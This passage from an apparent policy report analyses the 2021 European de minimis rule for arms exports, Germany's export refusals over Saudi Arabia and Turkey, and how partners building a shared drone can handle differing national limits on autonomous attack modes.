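| Sub-assembly from a French supplier | €150,000 | 3.75% | €100,000 | Yes, the supplier is above 2% | 20% |
| Item from another French supplier | €60,000 | 1.5% | €50,000 | No, the supplier is below 2% | 20% |

The vehicle contains €850,000 of German parts, or 21.25 per cent, but the official share is exactly 20 per cent. The 2 per cent rule makes the official share less accurate so that the integrator doesn't have to question hundreds of small suppliers.

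Tracing where the parts of a supplier's product come from can also lower a partner's share. The UK government's *Guidance for Certificate of Integration* (2026) gives an example in which a British integrator buys 3 per cent of a system from France and 30 per cent from Germany. Half of the German delivery turns out to be French. The French share is therefore 18 per cent and the German share 15 per cent, both under the threshold. If the whole delivery had counted as German, Germany would have been well above it.

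The guidance departs from Annex 2 on one point. It leaves out a Spanish part that is worth 1.5 per cent of the system and arrives inside the 3 per cent delivery from France, on the grounds that the part itself is too small. Annex 2 applies the 2 per cent test to the direct supplier, and the supplier in France is large enough for its Spanish purchases to count. Both readings give the same result for the invented vehicle, but they could differ for a system close to the threshold.

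The companies do most of the reporting. The French integrator works out each party's share and reports it to the French authorities and to its suppliers. The German supplier reports its own share to the German authorities, who can ask their French counterparts to confirm the integrator's figures. The parties have also agreed a standard integration certificate with a section on the end user. Berlin may therefore still learn who the buyer is, although it can no longer demand a promise from that buyer.

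If the Gulf state also orders €400,000 of spare parts, the contract is worth €4.4 million, but the German share stays at 20 per cent because Annex 2 leaves out spare parts, maintenance, training and repairs. If the spares counted, the share would fall to 18.2 per cent. Without this exclusion, a seller could dilute a partner's share by adding services, and a €4 million support contract would halve it to 10 per cent. When the Gulf state later needs spares for the German parts, Germany must apply the same lenient rule as it did to the original sale. Otherwise, a supplier state could put the buyer's vehicles out of service by refusing spares.

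### Exactly 20 per cent

The partner's share of the invented vehicle is exactly 20 per cent, and the agreement is inconsistent about that case. Under Article 3, the rule applies if that share "remains below" the threshold. Under Annex 2, it applies if the share "does not exceed" 20 per cent. The rule therefore covers the vehicle under Annex 2 but not under Article 3.

The same mismatch appears in the German text that the UK government laid before Parliament, with *unterhalb* (below) in Article 3 and *übersteigt nicht* (does not exceed) in Annex 2. The agreement is authentic in French, German and Spanish, so this is not a translation error. Annex 2 is probably the better guide, since Article 3 leaves the detailed rules to it. British officials have used both wordings, with "less than 20%" in their March guidance and "does not exceed 20%" in the Export Control Joint Unit's September notice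 on the new open licence.

American rules are similarly inconsistent. The general US rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, set one threshold at 10 per cent "or less". For Iran, the US Treasury's sanctions regulations require "less than 10 percent". Few products will fall exactly on a threshold, and a company whose product does can remove a few euros' worth of parts.

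### American rules, with and without percentages

*Part 734* of the US dual-use rules, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets the threshold for American parts in foreign products. As it stood in August 2026, a foreign product generally falls outside the rules if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent if the product is going to one of a few countries under the tightest restrictions, such as Iran. If the 20 per cent of German parts in the hypothetical vehicle were ordinary American dual-use parts, France could sell it to the Gulf state without US permission.

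Below its threshold, the United States gives up control of the product altogether, while Germany still issues a licence and can object in exceptional situations. BIS also counts only the American parts that would need a licence for the buyer's country, so the counted American share of the same machine can be 5 per cent for one customer and 30 per cent for another.

For some products, BIS sets no minimum. A single American chip inside certain foreign chipmaking machines can bring the whole machine under US rules if the machine is going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, though BIS exempts some exports. Foreign products that contain certain American military parts can also fall under US rules if they are going to an embargoed country.

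The US arms regulations, ITAR, have no general percentage threshold. Under the State Department's *22 CFR Part 120*, a built-in American part stays controlled whatever its share of the value, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020) calls this the see-through rule.

A company that wants to avoid a foreign veto under ITAR can only do so by using no ITAR-controlled parts. French manufacturers were in much the same position with German parts before the agreement, because a single gasket was enough to give Germany a veto. The 20 per cent rule gives them a reason to keep German suppliers, as long as German parts make up no more than a fifth of the system's value.

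### Britain's open licence

Until September 2026, a British supplier that wanted to use Article 3 had to apply for a licence, state the maximum British share and describe the final system. Officials promised to refuse only in exceptional situations, which was slightly firmer than their promise to "not normally" refuse under the other two articles.

Since 9 September, companies that meet the conditions of a British open general export licence have not needed to make these applications. The government issued the licence under Article 26 of the Export Control Order 2008 (O'Kane, *UK general licence authorises de minimis exports to France, Germany & Spain*, 2026). A supplier registers once, says where it will keep its records, and can then ship specified military goods, software and technology to France, Germany or Spain for integration. Officials may inspect the records later. Germany took a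 similar step much earlier for projects with France (WorldECR, *New German licence for military projects in France includes 'de minimis'*, 2020).

Unlike Article 3, the UK government's *Open General Export Licence* (2026) applies only if the finished system is going to a destination that the licence does not exclude. Britain has therefore decided in advance which buyers need a closer look. A supplier whose French customer sells to an excluded destination can still apply for an individual licence and rely on the promise in Article 3.

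The open licence saves time because nobody checks the calculation before the goods leave. If the integrator has made a mistake, officials may discover it only at an inspection, after the vehicle has reached the Gulf.

### Staying under the line

Companies know the threshold in advance, so they can design products to stay below it. The French manufacturer in the example could fit a €200,000 French radio as part of the vehicle, which would raise the total to €4.2 million and reduce the German share to 19 per cent. Spare parts worth twice as much had no effect, because they don't count towards the total.

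The manufacturer could also lower the official share without physically changing the vehicle, by splitting the €150,000 sub-assembly between two French suppliers at €75,000 each. Each supplier's portion would then be below the 2 per cent line, so the €100,000 of German parts would drop out of the count and the official share would return to 17.5 per cent.

Prices are even easier to adjust. The British guidance defines the value of supplied goods as the cost invoiced to the recipient, excluding logistics, maintenance, training, repairs and spares. A German supplier could take €40,000 off the price of its parts and add it to a training contract, which would lower the share to 19 per cent. BIS has a rule for part of this problem, which Annex 2 lacks. When a manufacturer and its American supplier belong to the same group and trade below market prices, they must use the price an unrelated customer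 would pay.

The share can also change by accident. Annex 2 does not define the value of the final system. If it is the sale price, and the French sales team gave the Gulf state a €100,000 discount, the German share would rise to 20.5 per cent and Berlin would get its ordinary say over the sale.

These manoeuvres matter only near the threshold. The manufacturer of a system with 40 per cent German content cannot get under it through invoicing, so it would have to replace German suppliers or seek recognition under Article 2.

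### What value measures badly

A part's price is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the German contribution is a €30,000 targeting sensor, less than 1 per cent of the vehicle's value. The gun cannot hit anything without it, yet Germany must license it without delay. If the German contribution is instead €1 million of steel hull sections, Germany keeps its usual licensing powers, even though the French company could probably buy those parts elsewhere.

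Governments know this, so they created Annex 3, and BIS sets no minimum American share for chipmaking machines that contain an American chip. Both rules name the sensitive goods directly. But somebody has to keep the list current, and Annex 3 mostly covers traditional weapons and their main components. It includes missile seekers but not the sensors and fire-control electronics of armoured vehicles.

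Software fits the method worst. A company can copy it at almost no cost and can largely choose how much of a contract price to assign to it. BIS lets companies value foreign-made software partly by estimating its future sales, which is at best an informed guess. BIS also does not count the technology and source code used to design a physical product as part of that product, so a machine designed entirely with American know-how can have an American share of zero. For this reason, separate US rules cover some products made with American technology. Any numerical threshold for AI models would also need a number that tracks what governments care about, which would be just as hard to find. The parties to the 2021 agreement can revise the 20 per cent figure in their permanent body, but no percentage of value would separate sensitive parts, such as sensors, from ordinary ones, such as steel.

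## What happens when a partner refuses

Refusals prompted many of the rules described so far. In the best-known European cases, Germany was the partner that refused and Saudi Arabia was usually the buyer. Several of the sales later went ahead or became possible again because of diplomacy, a change of government or a new view of the buyer, not because of any legal procedure. By then some companies had lost money and begun to redesign their products without German parts.

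### Truck chassis for Saudi Arabia, 2012

In 2012 French manufacturers had Saudi orders for 347 vehicles. Nexter was to build 279 Aravis armoured vehicles, and MBDA and Lohr were to build 68 vehicles armed with Mistral air-defence missiles. All of them needed the chassis of the Unimog, a Mercedes truck, and Mercedes needed the German government's permission to supply it. BATTLESPACE Updates' *Military Vehicle News* (2013) described the resulting strain between France and Germany.

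Asian Defence News (2013) carried the same report in full. Mercedes missed a delivery to Lohr on 15 September 2012 and another to Nexter on 15 October. Lohr's chairman said that this had disrupted manufacturing and "carries a cost", though he gave no figure and expected to get clearance. The report contained no official German reason, only the remark that arms sales to Saudi Arabia were controversial in Germany because of human rights. The French may have found this harder to accept because the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann was reportedly in talks to sell the same customer 30 Dingo armoured vehicles and Leopard 2 tanks.

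French politicians first asked the German parliament for help. On 19 December the chairs of the defence committees in both French houses wrote to Susanne Kastner, who chaired the Bundestag's defence committee. In a reply that arrived on 8 January, she wrote that her committee did not oversee arms exports because they were the federal government's responsibility.

The two governments settled the matter. In January 2013 the French deputy Jacques Myard, in *Question écrite n° 15395*, asked the defence minister what he would do about the German veto. (Myard put the order at nearly 500 vehicles, well above the press figure.) The ministry answered in December 2016 that French diplomats and officials had explained to the Germans the background to the contracts, the relationship with the customer and the type of vehicle, and that the two sides had reached an agreement on delivering the chassis. It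 mentioned no conditions and gave no date for the agreement. It did not claim that Germany had broken any promise, and wrote that export licences were a sovereign decision for each state.

### Missile launchers and armoured vehicles, 2014

In 2014, the National Front deputy Marion Maréchal-Le Pen cited press reports of more German refusals in *Question écrite n° 64414* to the defence minister. Since the start of the year, Berlin had reportedly blocked anti-tank missiles for a Gulf state, which it could do because Germany made the launchers. It was also reportedly blocking armoured vehicles for a country in the Middle East. She asked whether France should return to purely national production.

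According to a National Assembly report from 2000, the Debré-Schmidt agreements required a partner that vetoed a sale to let the other partner make the missing parts itself, a rule that has since dropped out of the debate. The objector could refuse to supply a sale it disapproved of, but could not block it. Making a complicated part this way would be slow and expensive, but the threat alone might deter casual vetoes, since the objector's own factory would lose the work.

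The ministry replied that the agreements did not clearly cover equipment that a company in one country had developed with its own money, using parts from the other. The French minister had proposed in the summer of 2013 that the two governments clarify this. They did so six years later, with the 20 per cent rule of October 2019. The ministry also rejected purely national production, saying it would raise costs, leave less money to equip the forces and cause France to fall behind technologically. It did not tell Maréchal-Le Pen whether Germany had released the goods.

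### The Saudi halt and the Meteor missile

In October 2018, after Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, Germany went beyond these case-by-case refusals and stopped granting new licences for the kingdom. Reuters' *Airbus remodèle des avions sans pièces allemandes* (2019) reported that Berlin had also frozen deliveries it had already approved, but Géhin and Quéau wrote that it had not. Airbus reported losses within months, which suggests that at least some existing business stopped.

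The Meteor air-to-air missile was the most prominent export affected. Jane's (2019) reported that Saudi Arabia had signed a $1.1 billion contract for Meteors to arm its Typhoons. Bayern-Chemie, a German subsidiary of MBDA, makes the missile's propulsion system, including the booster and ramjet. In February 2019 the French newspaper La Tribune reported that Berlin was blocking the export.

Descôtes, the French ambassador, objected that the Meteor could only serve for air defence, because an air-to-air missile is not designed to strike the ground. This is a good answer to the worry that Saudi aircraft will bomb Yemeni civilians. It is weaker against the other reason for the halt, the Saudi state's murder of a critic, which was a reason not to arm the kingdom at all.

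According to Defense Mirror's *France Upset as Germany Blocks Meteor Missile Export to Saudi Arabia*, French companies compared Germany's decision with the American refusal, later lifted, over the Scalp missile for Egypt, and wanted to develop the German components themselves. The Meteor seems to have reached Saudi Arabia in the end. Forrester (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's F-35 option*, lists it among the weapons integrated on Saudi Typhoons, but does not say when or on what terms Germany released the parts.

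In February 2019 the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, went to Berlin and reportedly urged Germany to exempt large joint European projects, such as the Eurofighter and the older Tornado, from its ban on arms exports to Saudi Arabia (Shephard Media, *Germany under fire for Saudi arms export ban*). He argued that Britain would lose influence in Riyadh, including over the war in Yemen, if its commercial relationship with the kingdom changed. His German counterpart, Heiko Maas, replied that the ban stood and that any future decision would depend on developments in Yemen. By then the war had killed an estimated 10,000 people, and rights groups put the toll much higher.

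By May 2019, Germany's freeze on arms exports to Saudi Arabia had cost Airbus more than €190 million, according to Trevidic (2019), and the company was considering suing the German government in German courts. Middle East Eye's *Airbus to remove German parts from warplanes amid Saudi export freeze* reported that BAE Systems, which made about 14 per cent of its sales from Typhoons and other arms for Saudi Arabia, had warned that its results could suffer.

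### Five years without a decision on 48 Typhoons

The largest sale at stake was Britain's proposed sale of 48 more Typhoons to Saudi Arabia for about $13 billion, on top of the 72 the kingdom had ordered in 2007. Germany, as a partner nation, could veto it.

A new German government of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats took office in December 2021 and kept the objection. According to Defense News, its policy was to sell no weapons to parties to the war in Yemen, and it also objected to Saudi human rights violations. Saudi officials threatened to buy other fighters.

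In January 2024, Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced during a visit to Israel that Germany would no longer oppose the sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia. Chancellor Olaf Scholz backed her the next day. Baerbock pointed out that the Saudi air force had used its Eurofighters to intercept missiles and drones fired at Israel by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement it had been fighting since 2015. Her party, the Greens, reacted angrily.

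The German government changed its position on the sale because it had come to see Saudi Arabia differently. In 2018 it regarded the country as a party to a war that was killing civilians, and by 2024 as a state that was helping to contain a wider war. French ministers had made a fairly similar argument in 2019, when they defended their own sales by pointing to Houthi attacks on Saudi territory. A new government does not explain the German change, because the same coalition had opposed the sale for two years, and nobody used a legal procedure.

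Pressure from partners probably mattered too, but how much is unclear. Dan Darling, an analyst at Forecast International, told Defense News that British pressure had combined with a more hard-headed mood in Berlin after Russia invaded Ukraine. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation consultant, thought Germany's credibility as a partner was at stake. But Britain had been pressing since at least February 2019 without success, so the interceptions better explain the timing.

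Germany's consent has not yet led to any reported order. In the RAND commentary *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024), written weeks after the German decision, Stuart Dee noted media suggestions that Saudi Arabia might split its order between Britain and France, and added that Riyadh might want to protect itself against future trouble over spare parts. A fighter needs spares for decades, so a buyer that has seen one partner block a sale has reason to fear that the same partner will later ground its fleet by withholding them.

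In September 2026 the US State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia, in a package worth $24.3 billion. The Typhoon proposal was also for 48 aircraft, though that may be a coincidence, and approval is not yet a contract. Forrester's description of the Saudi fleet that month includes no Typhoons beyond the original 72. It also includes ageing Tornados that the kingdom had planned to retire around 2030, so the Typhoon has little time left to replace them.

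The threat that changed German minds remains. *Royal Air Force Deploys Typhoon Fighters to Saudi Arabia* (Gray, 2026) reported in October that Britain is sending its own Typhoons to help shoot down Houthi missiles and drones. The RAF will now fly the missions that the kingdom could have flown with the extra aircraft.

### Forty Typhoons for Turkey

Turkey belongs to NATO, so the German presumption against selling war weapons to third countries did not apply. Germany held up the sale of 40 Typhoons anyway.

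European governments had been uneasy about arming Turkey since at least October 2019, when it launched an offensive in northern Syria. According to Géhin and Quéau, the EU's foreign ministers declined to impose a common embargo and agreed only to coordinate national policies, after which several member states imposed their own. In April 2025 the German press reported that the outgoing government was blocking the Typhoons because of the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, President Erdoğan's main rival.

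The United States conditionally approved F-16s for Turkey in January 2024, which Dee thought weakened the case for the Typhoon. Turkey still pursued the Typhoon. A new German coalition under Friedrich Merz took office in May 2025, and Germany gave its written consent in July.

The change of government in Berlin is the most obvious cause, since İmamoğlu was still in prison when Germany agreed, but it is probably not the only one. Turkey has a large army and a long Black Sea coast, and European governments rearming against Russia had become keener to keep it as a close ally. Turkey's persistence also helped, because there was still a sale to approve when the government changed.

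Unlike the Saudi proposal, the Turkish one has reached production. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 new Typhoons from Britain. *Turkish pilots begin flight training under Eurofighter Typhoon procurement* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported the start of flight training in September 2026, and two months later *BAE starts front-fuselage assembly for Türkiye's first Typhoon* (Singsit, 2026) reported that production had begun.

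The first deliveries are not due until the end of the decade, according to Aviation Week's *Turkish Pilots Ready To Begin Eurofighter Training In UK*, so Turkey is also looking for used aircraft. The British deal allows Qatar and Oman to supply some of their Eurofighters under separate contracts. In October 2026 the Turkish defence ministry was waiting for a contract from Qatar, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Turkey to buy Eurofighter Typhoon jets from Qatar, waiting for sale contract*. Such a transfer would normally need re-export consent, so a supplier state can keep a say over a fighter for many years after the first sale.

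### Which articles would apply today

Britain joined the 2021 agreement in December 2025, after all of these refusals. The French cases also came before the Franco-German deal of October 2019, which preceded the agreement. If the same disputes arose now, the agreement would cover most of them, with gaps.

| Refusal | What would apply now | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Unimog chassis, 2012 | Article 3, if German parts made up less than 20 per cent of the vehicle; otherwise Article 2, if the governments had recognised the project | A chassis is a large part of a vehicle's price, and Lohr's vehicle also had a German turret |
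| Anti-tank missiles, 2014 | Article 1, if they came from a joint government programme | Otherwise Article 3 would not help, because Annex 3 excludes anti-tank weapons and missiles |
| Meteor for Saudi Arabia | Article 1, between France, Germany, Spain and the UK | Italy and Sweden, the other partners in the missile, are not parties |
| Typhoons for Saudi Arabia and Turkey | Article 1, between Germany, Spain and the UK | Italy keeps its rights under the older four-nation arrangements |

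Germany would have had to object to the Typhoon sales within two months. But nothing in Article 1 makes an objection lapse, so Germany could still have held up the Saudi sale for five years.

The agreement's restriction on the grounds for refusal might have mattered more. The war in Yemen and the Khashoggi murder count as "direct interests" of Germany only if the term is read generously enough to include its duty to obey European export law. Germany's refusal over Turkey is harder to defend. If it objected because of a mayor's arrest, that comes close to the "purely political grounds" that British officials think the agreement rules out.

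Germany would also have had to propose alternatives. For the Saudi orders, it could have released the parts for air-to-air missiles and withheld those for bombs. Article 1 would not have compelled Germany to offer this, but if it didn't, its officials would have had to explain why to their partners.

No dispute under the agreement has become public since France, Germany and Spain began to apply it in 2021. The agreement may be working, governments may be settling their disagreements before a sale gets far enough to attract attention, or no hard case may have come up yet. The agreement would be tested if Saudi Arabia decided to buy Typhoons after all and Germany had a government less favourable to exports.

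### Was Germany wrong to refuse?

Germans who support strict controls start from the premise that weapons are instruments of violence. *Für eine strenge Rüstungsexportkontrolle in Deutschland und Europa* (Mutschler, 2019) argued that governments should therefore judge the arms trade by criteria similar to those for using force, and that exports to third countries should be exceptions that the government has to justify explicitly. *Gegenseitiges Vertrauen durch gemeinsame Exportkontrolle*, by the Green politicians Keul and Bütikofer (2019), replied directly to Descôtes. It welcomed cooperation with France and the savings this could bring, but disagreed with the aim of presenting future European projects as export successes from the outset.

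The law also supported Germany's halt. The constitution forbids anyone to make, transport or sell weapons of war without the federal government's permission. The EU Common Position requires a government to refuse an export if it finds a clear risk that the weapons will be misused, and in 2018 there was plenty of evidence of that risk with Saudi forces. On the merits, Germany's halt is easier to defend than other governments' decision to keep selling.

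The partners' stronger complaint is that they could not predict German decisions. Küntzler and Longuet (2026), researchers at the same Brussels peace institute as Géhin and Quéau, provide some support for it from outside the arms industry. In *Les exportations d'armes de l'Allemagne*, they examined German exports to Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Israel and found that successive governments had made decisions at odds with the principles they professed. Mutschler, who wants fewer exports, also thinks that German practice falls short of Germany's own standard.

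In the Saudi case, Maas told the British in 2019 that the ban depended on Yemen, but Baerbock later lifted Germany's objection because of missiles aimed at Israel. A British official who had watched only Yemen would not have foreseen the change. Both decisions may have been reasonable when they were made, but a partner cannot plan production when the reasons for a refusal change like this.

The German industry lobbyist Hans Christoph Atzpodien (2019), in *Deutscher Rüstungsexport*, wrote that arms exports had always met more public criticism in Germany than in other European countries, although the German rules were already highly restrictive. If so, stricter rules would not make German policy easier to predict, because ministers would still face pressure to restrict exports further whenever a buyer was in the news.

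### Designing around Germany

Partners can respond to an unpredictable supplier by removing its parts from their designs, making the parts themselves, or no longer starting projects with it. Companies talked about all three after 2018, but there is less evidence that they followed through.

The most concrete case is the C295, a military transport aircraft that Airbus assembles in Spain. In early 2019 company sources told Reuters that Airbus, which itself has large factories in Germany, had decided to redesign the aircraft without German components. Its chief executive, Tom Enders, had said a few weeks earlier that Airbus might consider products free of German parts, and complained of Germany's "moral high ground attitude".

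Emmanuel Levacher, who ran the French vehicle maker Arquus, told Jane's that he had trouble getting German subcomponents for vehicles destined for Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Indonesia and India. Descôtes saw the underlying problem as the length of companies' commitments. Their investment decisions bind them for decades, so legal uncertainty is enough to push them towards "German-free" designs even if most of their applications succeed.

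Most of this evidence consists of threats made during a lobbying campaign by people who wanted Berlin to change its policy. Little of it shows factories leaving Germany. Géhin and Quéau note that after Germany blocked the Saudi order for towing vehicles, the French subcontractor Nicolas Industrie instead moved its remaining business to Germany, because its main shareholder was German.

The evidence that refusals drove buyers to the French Rafale is also mixed. Dee listed India, South Korea, Finland, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland as countries that had declined the Typhoon. India and the Emirates bought the Rafale, but the other three chose American fighters. Dee did not attribute any of these losses to a German veto, though he did think that the partners' differing export controls and the complicated institutions behind the aircraft made it harder to sell. The link to German policy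 is clearest in the Saudi case, but the only sign of a move to the Rafale there was those media reports in early 2024, and the kingdom has since turned to the F-35.

Article 3 of the 2021 agreement removes much of the reason for redesigning an aircraft like the C295, but the agreement came more than two years after Airbus started looking for replacement parts. A manufacturer that has already paid to test and certify another supplier's part has little reason to pay again to switch back.

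## Building one system for partners with different limits on use

Partners who expect to use a weapon differently have to agree on how to handle those differences while engineers are still writing the specification. This is easy for most equipment, since two armies can buy the same truck and drive it under different orders. Software that selects or attacks targets is harder, because part of the decision to use force is built into the product both governments paid for.

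Take an invented drone that France and Germany develop together. Its software recognises armoured vehicles in camera images, and it can attack in three modes:

- In approval mode, the drone proposes a target and fires only if an operator agrees.
- In veto mode, it fires after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it.
- In area mode, it attacks any armoured vehicle it recognises inside a box on the map, even if jamming has cut the radio link.

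All three modes use the same camera, recognition software and warhead. If Germany accepts only approval mode, while France also wants veto mode, they need one specification that both can sign.

### French and German positions on autonomous weapons

In their stated positions, France and Germany are closer on autonomous weapons than on exports. In a 2016 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, France reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for weapons with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command. In 2018, Germany told the same talks that it used the term for weapons that completely exclude humans from decisions about their use, and that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was an indispensable feature. Nobody was building such a weapon, so neither government gave anything up by rejecting it.

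French and German political statements take the same position. Germany's 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and called for a worldwide ban. In 2019 the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. Even the invented drone's area mode might fall outside such a ban, because an officer draws the box and orders the launch.

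France and Germany differ more over the weapons that would remain legal. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accept lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders kept control of them. That could allow veto mode. German politicians have been more cautious. France was flying armed drones by the end of 2019, while the Bundestag argued for about a decade over whether German drones should carry weapons and approved arming them only in 2022.

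The American definitions are also under review. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller revision. If targeting software counts as a weapon, a state that supplies only the software to a joint programme must review it as one.

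### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". France and Germany are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own military rules.

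Article 36 requires each state to do its own review under the treaties that bind it, with no duty to publish the result or show it to anyone. Germany could therefore lawfully approve the hypothetical drone in approval mode only, while France also approved veto mode. The partners can pool their test data, as they do when certifying that an aircraft is safe to fly, but each government still reaches its own legal conclusion.

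Software updates also make it unclear when a review is finished. If engineers retrain the drone's recognition software on new images, it may mistake different things for armoured vehicles. Article 36 does not specify how large a change makes a weapon new, so one partner may repeat its review after an update that another treats as routine maintenance. Partners can avoid some of these disagreements by agreeing in advance which changes require all of them to review the weapon again.

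### Building everyone's version to the strictest rule

Partners can give everyone a system that meets the most restrictive member's rules. The hypothetical drone would then have only approval mode, and France would have to give up veto mode or develop it alone.

The Eurodrone, a surveillance drone that Germany, France, Italy and Spain are building together, shows how one partner's requirements can raise costs for the others. Germany wanted to fly it over its own towns and in airspace shared with airliners, so it insisted on two engines for safety. French critics, who were thinking of operations in the Sahel, complained that this made the aircraft too heavy and expensive. It is more than twice as heavy as the single-engine American Reaper that France already flew. Archambault (2026) reports in *The Restructuring of FCAS* that France is reviewing its participation because of rising costs and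 delays. It is hard to say how much the second engine contributed to these problems, but every partner pays for it, including those that would have accepted a single engine.

A single version that leaves out any function a partner forbids is cheaper to test and maintain, and every partner knows what the others' version can do. But a partner that wants a forbidden function will look for it elsewhere, and the programme may lose the customer it most needs.

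A funder can impose a common rule too, as the EU has done through the European Defence Fund, which has almost €8 billion for joint research and development between 2021 and 2027. Article 10 of its founding law, Regulation (EU) 2021/697, bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. The exact wording limits the bar in several ways:

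- The bar requires the *possibility* of control. On a plain reading, the invented drone qualifies for funding because approval mode exists, even if a user can switch to area mode.
- It covers strikes against humans. Software that shoots down missiles falls outside it, and a drone that attacks crewed vehicles is open to argument.
- It leaves the Fund free to support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.
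- It applies to the Fund's money. A government may develop the same weapon with its own.

The regulation does not define meaningful human control. The Commission screens proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant, with help from independent experts, but the screening starts from the companies' self-assessment. The Commission does not check how armed forces configure the weapon after they buy it.

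The bar is still a useful minimum because it applies to every partner in a funded project without further negotiation. But the Fund's rules run only to the end of 2027, and in July 2025 the Commission proposed merging the Fund into a larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. The bar will continue only if legislators write it into the new regulation.

### A shared core with national software and data

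Partners can build a common system that keeps every function and let each state load its own settings. The hypothetical drone would read its permitted modes from a national file. Germany's file would list only approval mode, while France's would list both approval and veto modes.

The F-35 fighter works partly in this way. Its computers use mission data files, which differ by region and operator, to identify radars and other threats. Britain and Australia prepare theirs in a shared laboratory at an American air base in Florida, and Norway and Italy share another there. These allies can adapt the data without asking every other operator, but the United States controls the core software and hosts the laboratories. A state that relies on a setting to keep its forces within its law should therefore find out who can overwrite that setting.

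FCAS was supposed to apply the same idea to an entire air force. Archambault explains that the joint fighter belonged to a common set of weapons, which France, Germany and Spain would each connect to a national programme. France treated the nuclear-armed version of the fighter and its link to the French nuclear missile as national. French experts told him that any limits on sharing information with Germany would affect only these parts.

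A state can add its own data, codes and some weapons to a shared system later, but this does not work for requirements that shape the airframe. A fighter that lands on an aircraft carrier needs a stronger structure, and one that carries a large nuclear missile needs room for it. The partners were still arguing about the size of their joint fighter in September 2025. In January 2026 Chancellor Merz pointed out that Germany did not need a nuclear-capable carrier aircraft, and in June Germany withdrew from the fighter project.

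Shared software also raises a moral objection that technical separation does not resolve. German engineers would have helped to build the recognition software that makes French veto mode possible, and German taxpayers would have paid for part of it. A German minister could truthfully tell the Bundestag that German drones cannot fire without approval, but could not claim that Germany had no part in building a drone that can. Partners also have to decide which national file a foreign customer gets, or they will argue about it when the first customer appears.

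### The ethics working group on the combat air system

FCAS also produced the best-known attempt to settle such questions during design. In 2019 Airbus Defence and Space and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that works on defence information systems, set up a working group on the responsible use of technology in FCAS. It brought together engineers, officials, academics and people from think tanks and churches.

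The group wanted engineers to build ethical and legal requirements into the system from the beginning, so that operators would not have to make up for a bad design later. Contributors evaluated planned uses of AI in FCAS, including target recognition, against a checklist that an expert group had written for the European Commission. The checklist was designed for civilian AI, and developers use it to assess their own work on matters such as human oversight, robustness and accountability. People from Airbus and Fraunhofer also proposed a demonstrator in which software would help an operator find enemy air defences and show why it had marked an object as a target.

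The proposal was sensible because an operator who sees only a red box around a vehicle can do little except trust the software, while one who sees that the software relied on a blurred outline has some reason to wait. On the hypothetical drone, such a display could help operators in approval mode make a real decision instead of approving by reflex. Governments would still have to decide whether to allow veto mode.

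There is no public sign that the group changed the common design. It was mainly a German initiative with no authority over the three governments' specification, and its industrial sponsor had an interest in showing that the project was responsible. The group's ideas were also never tested in flight, because FCAS did not reach the phase in which, Archambault writes, the companies would have built demonstrators. Drawing on interviews and documents, he attributes the collapse of the fighter to disputes over leadership, working practices and military requirements, and does not list ethics among the causes. The group's questions might have become contentious when the partners had to write the rules for attack software, but the project ended before then.

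### Splitting into national variants

Partners can also build separate versions. Germany's drone would then contain no code for veto or area mode, and France's would contain both. A German auditor could check that both modes were missing, which is more reassuring than finding them switched off.

The NH90 helicopter is the usual example of the problems variants cause. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands began developing it in 1992, with an army transport version and a naval version. As other countries joined, the two versions grew to more than twenty. Customers chose between two engines and fitted different electronics, and Sweden ordered a higher cabin. The small fleets of slightly different helicopters then needed their own tests, spare parts and upgrades.

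Norway ordered 14 naval NH90 helicopters in 2001 and cancelled the contract in June 2022, when only eight were fully operational. According to the Norwegian government, the fleet needed to fly 3,900 hours a year but had averaged about 700. Late deliveries and poor maintenance support contributed to the failure, as did the differences between variants. Those differences made the other problems harder to fix, because a solution for one fleet might not fit another.

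These variants reflected equipment preferences and had little to do with the laws of war. A version that differed only in its attack modes would be cheaper to maintain than a helicopter with a taller cabin. But software versions also diverge as each government asks for small changes, and engineers must then repair every fault and test the repair in each version.

A less capable variant might also settle an export dispute, but Eurofighter advertises that export customers get everything the partners have, according to a consortium representative quoted in Jennings's *Eurofighter affirms 'real deal' commitment to export customers*. Some Gulf customers have a newer radar than most of the partners' own fleets, so a weaker version would be hard to sell to them.

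### Leaving the limit to orders in operations

The cheapest method is to build one system with every function and let each government tell its own forces which functions they may use. Britain, Germany and Italy developed the Tornado combat aircraft together. In 2007 Germany sent reconnaissance Tornados to Afghanistan under a parliamentary mandate that ruled out close air support. Two years later, Britain sent much the same aircraft with orders to provide it.

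The partners avoid a dispute in the design phase, but commanders in a joint operation must remember what each contingent may do. Information is also harder to control than bombs. The German mandate restricted passing reconnaissance results to the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation, but the German government could not easily track a photograph once other allies had it.

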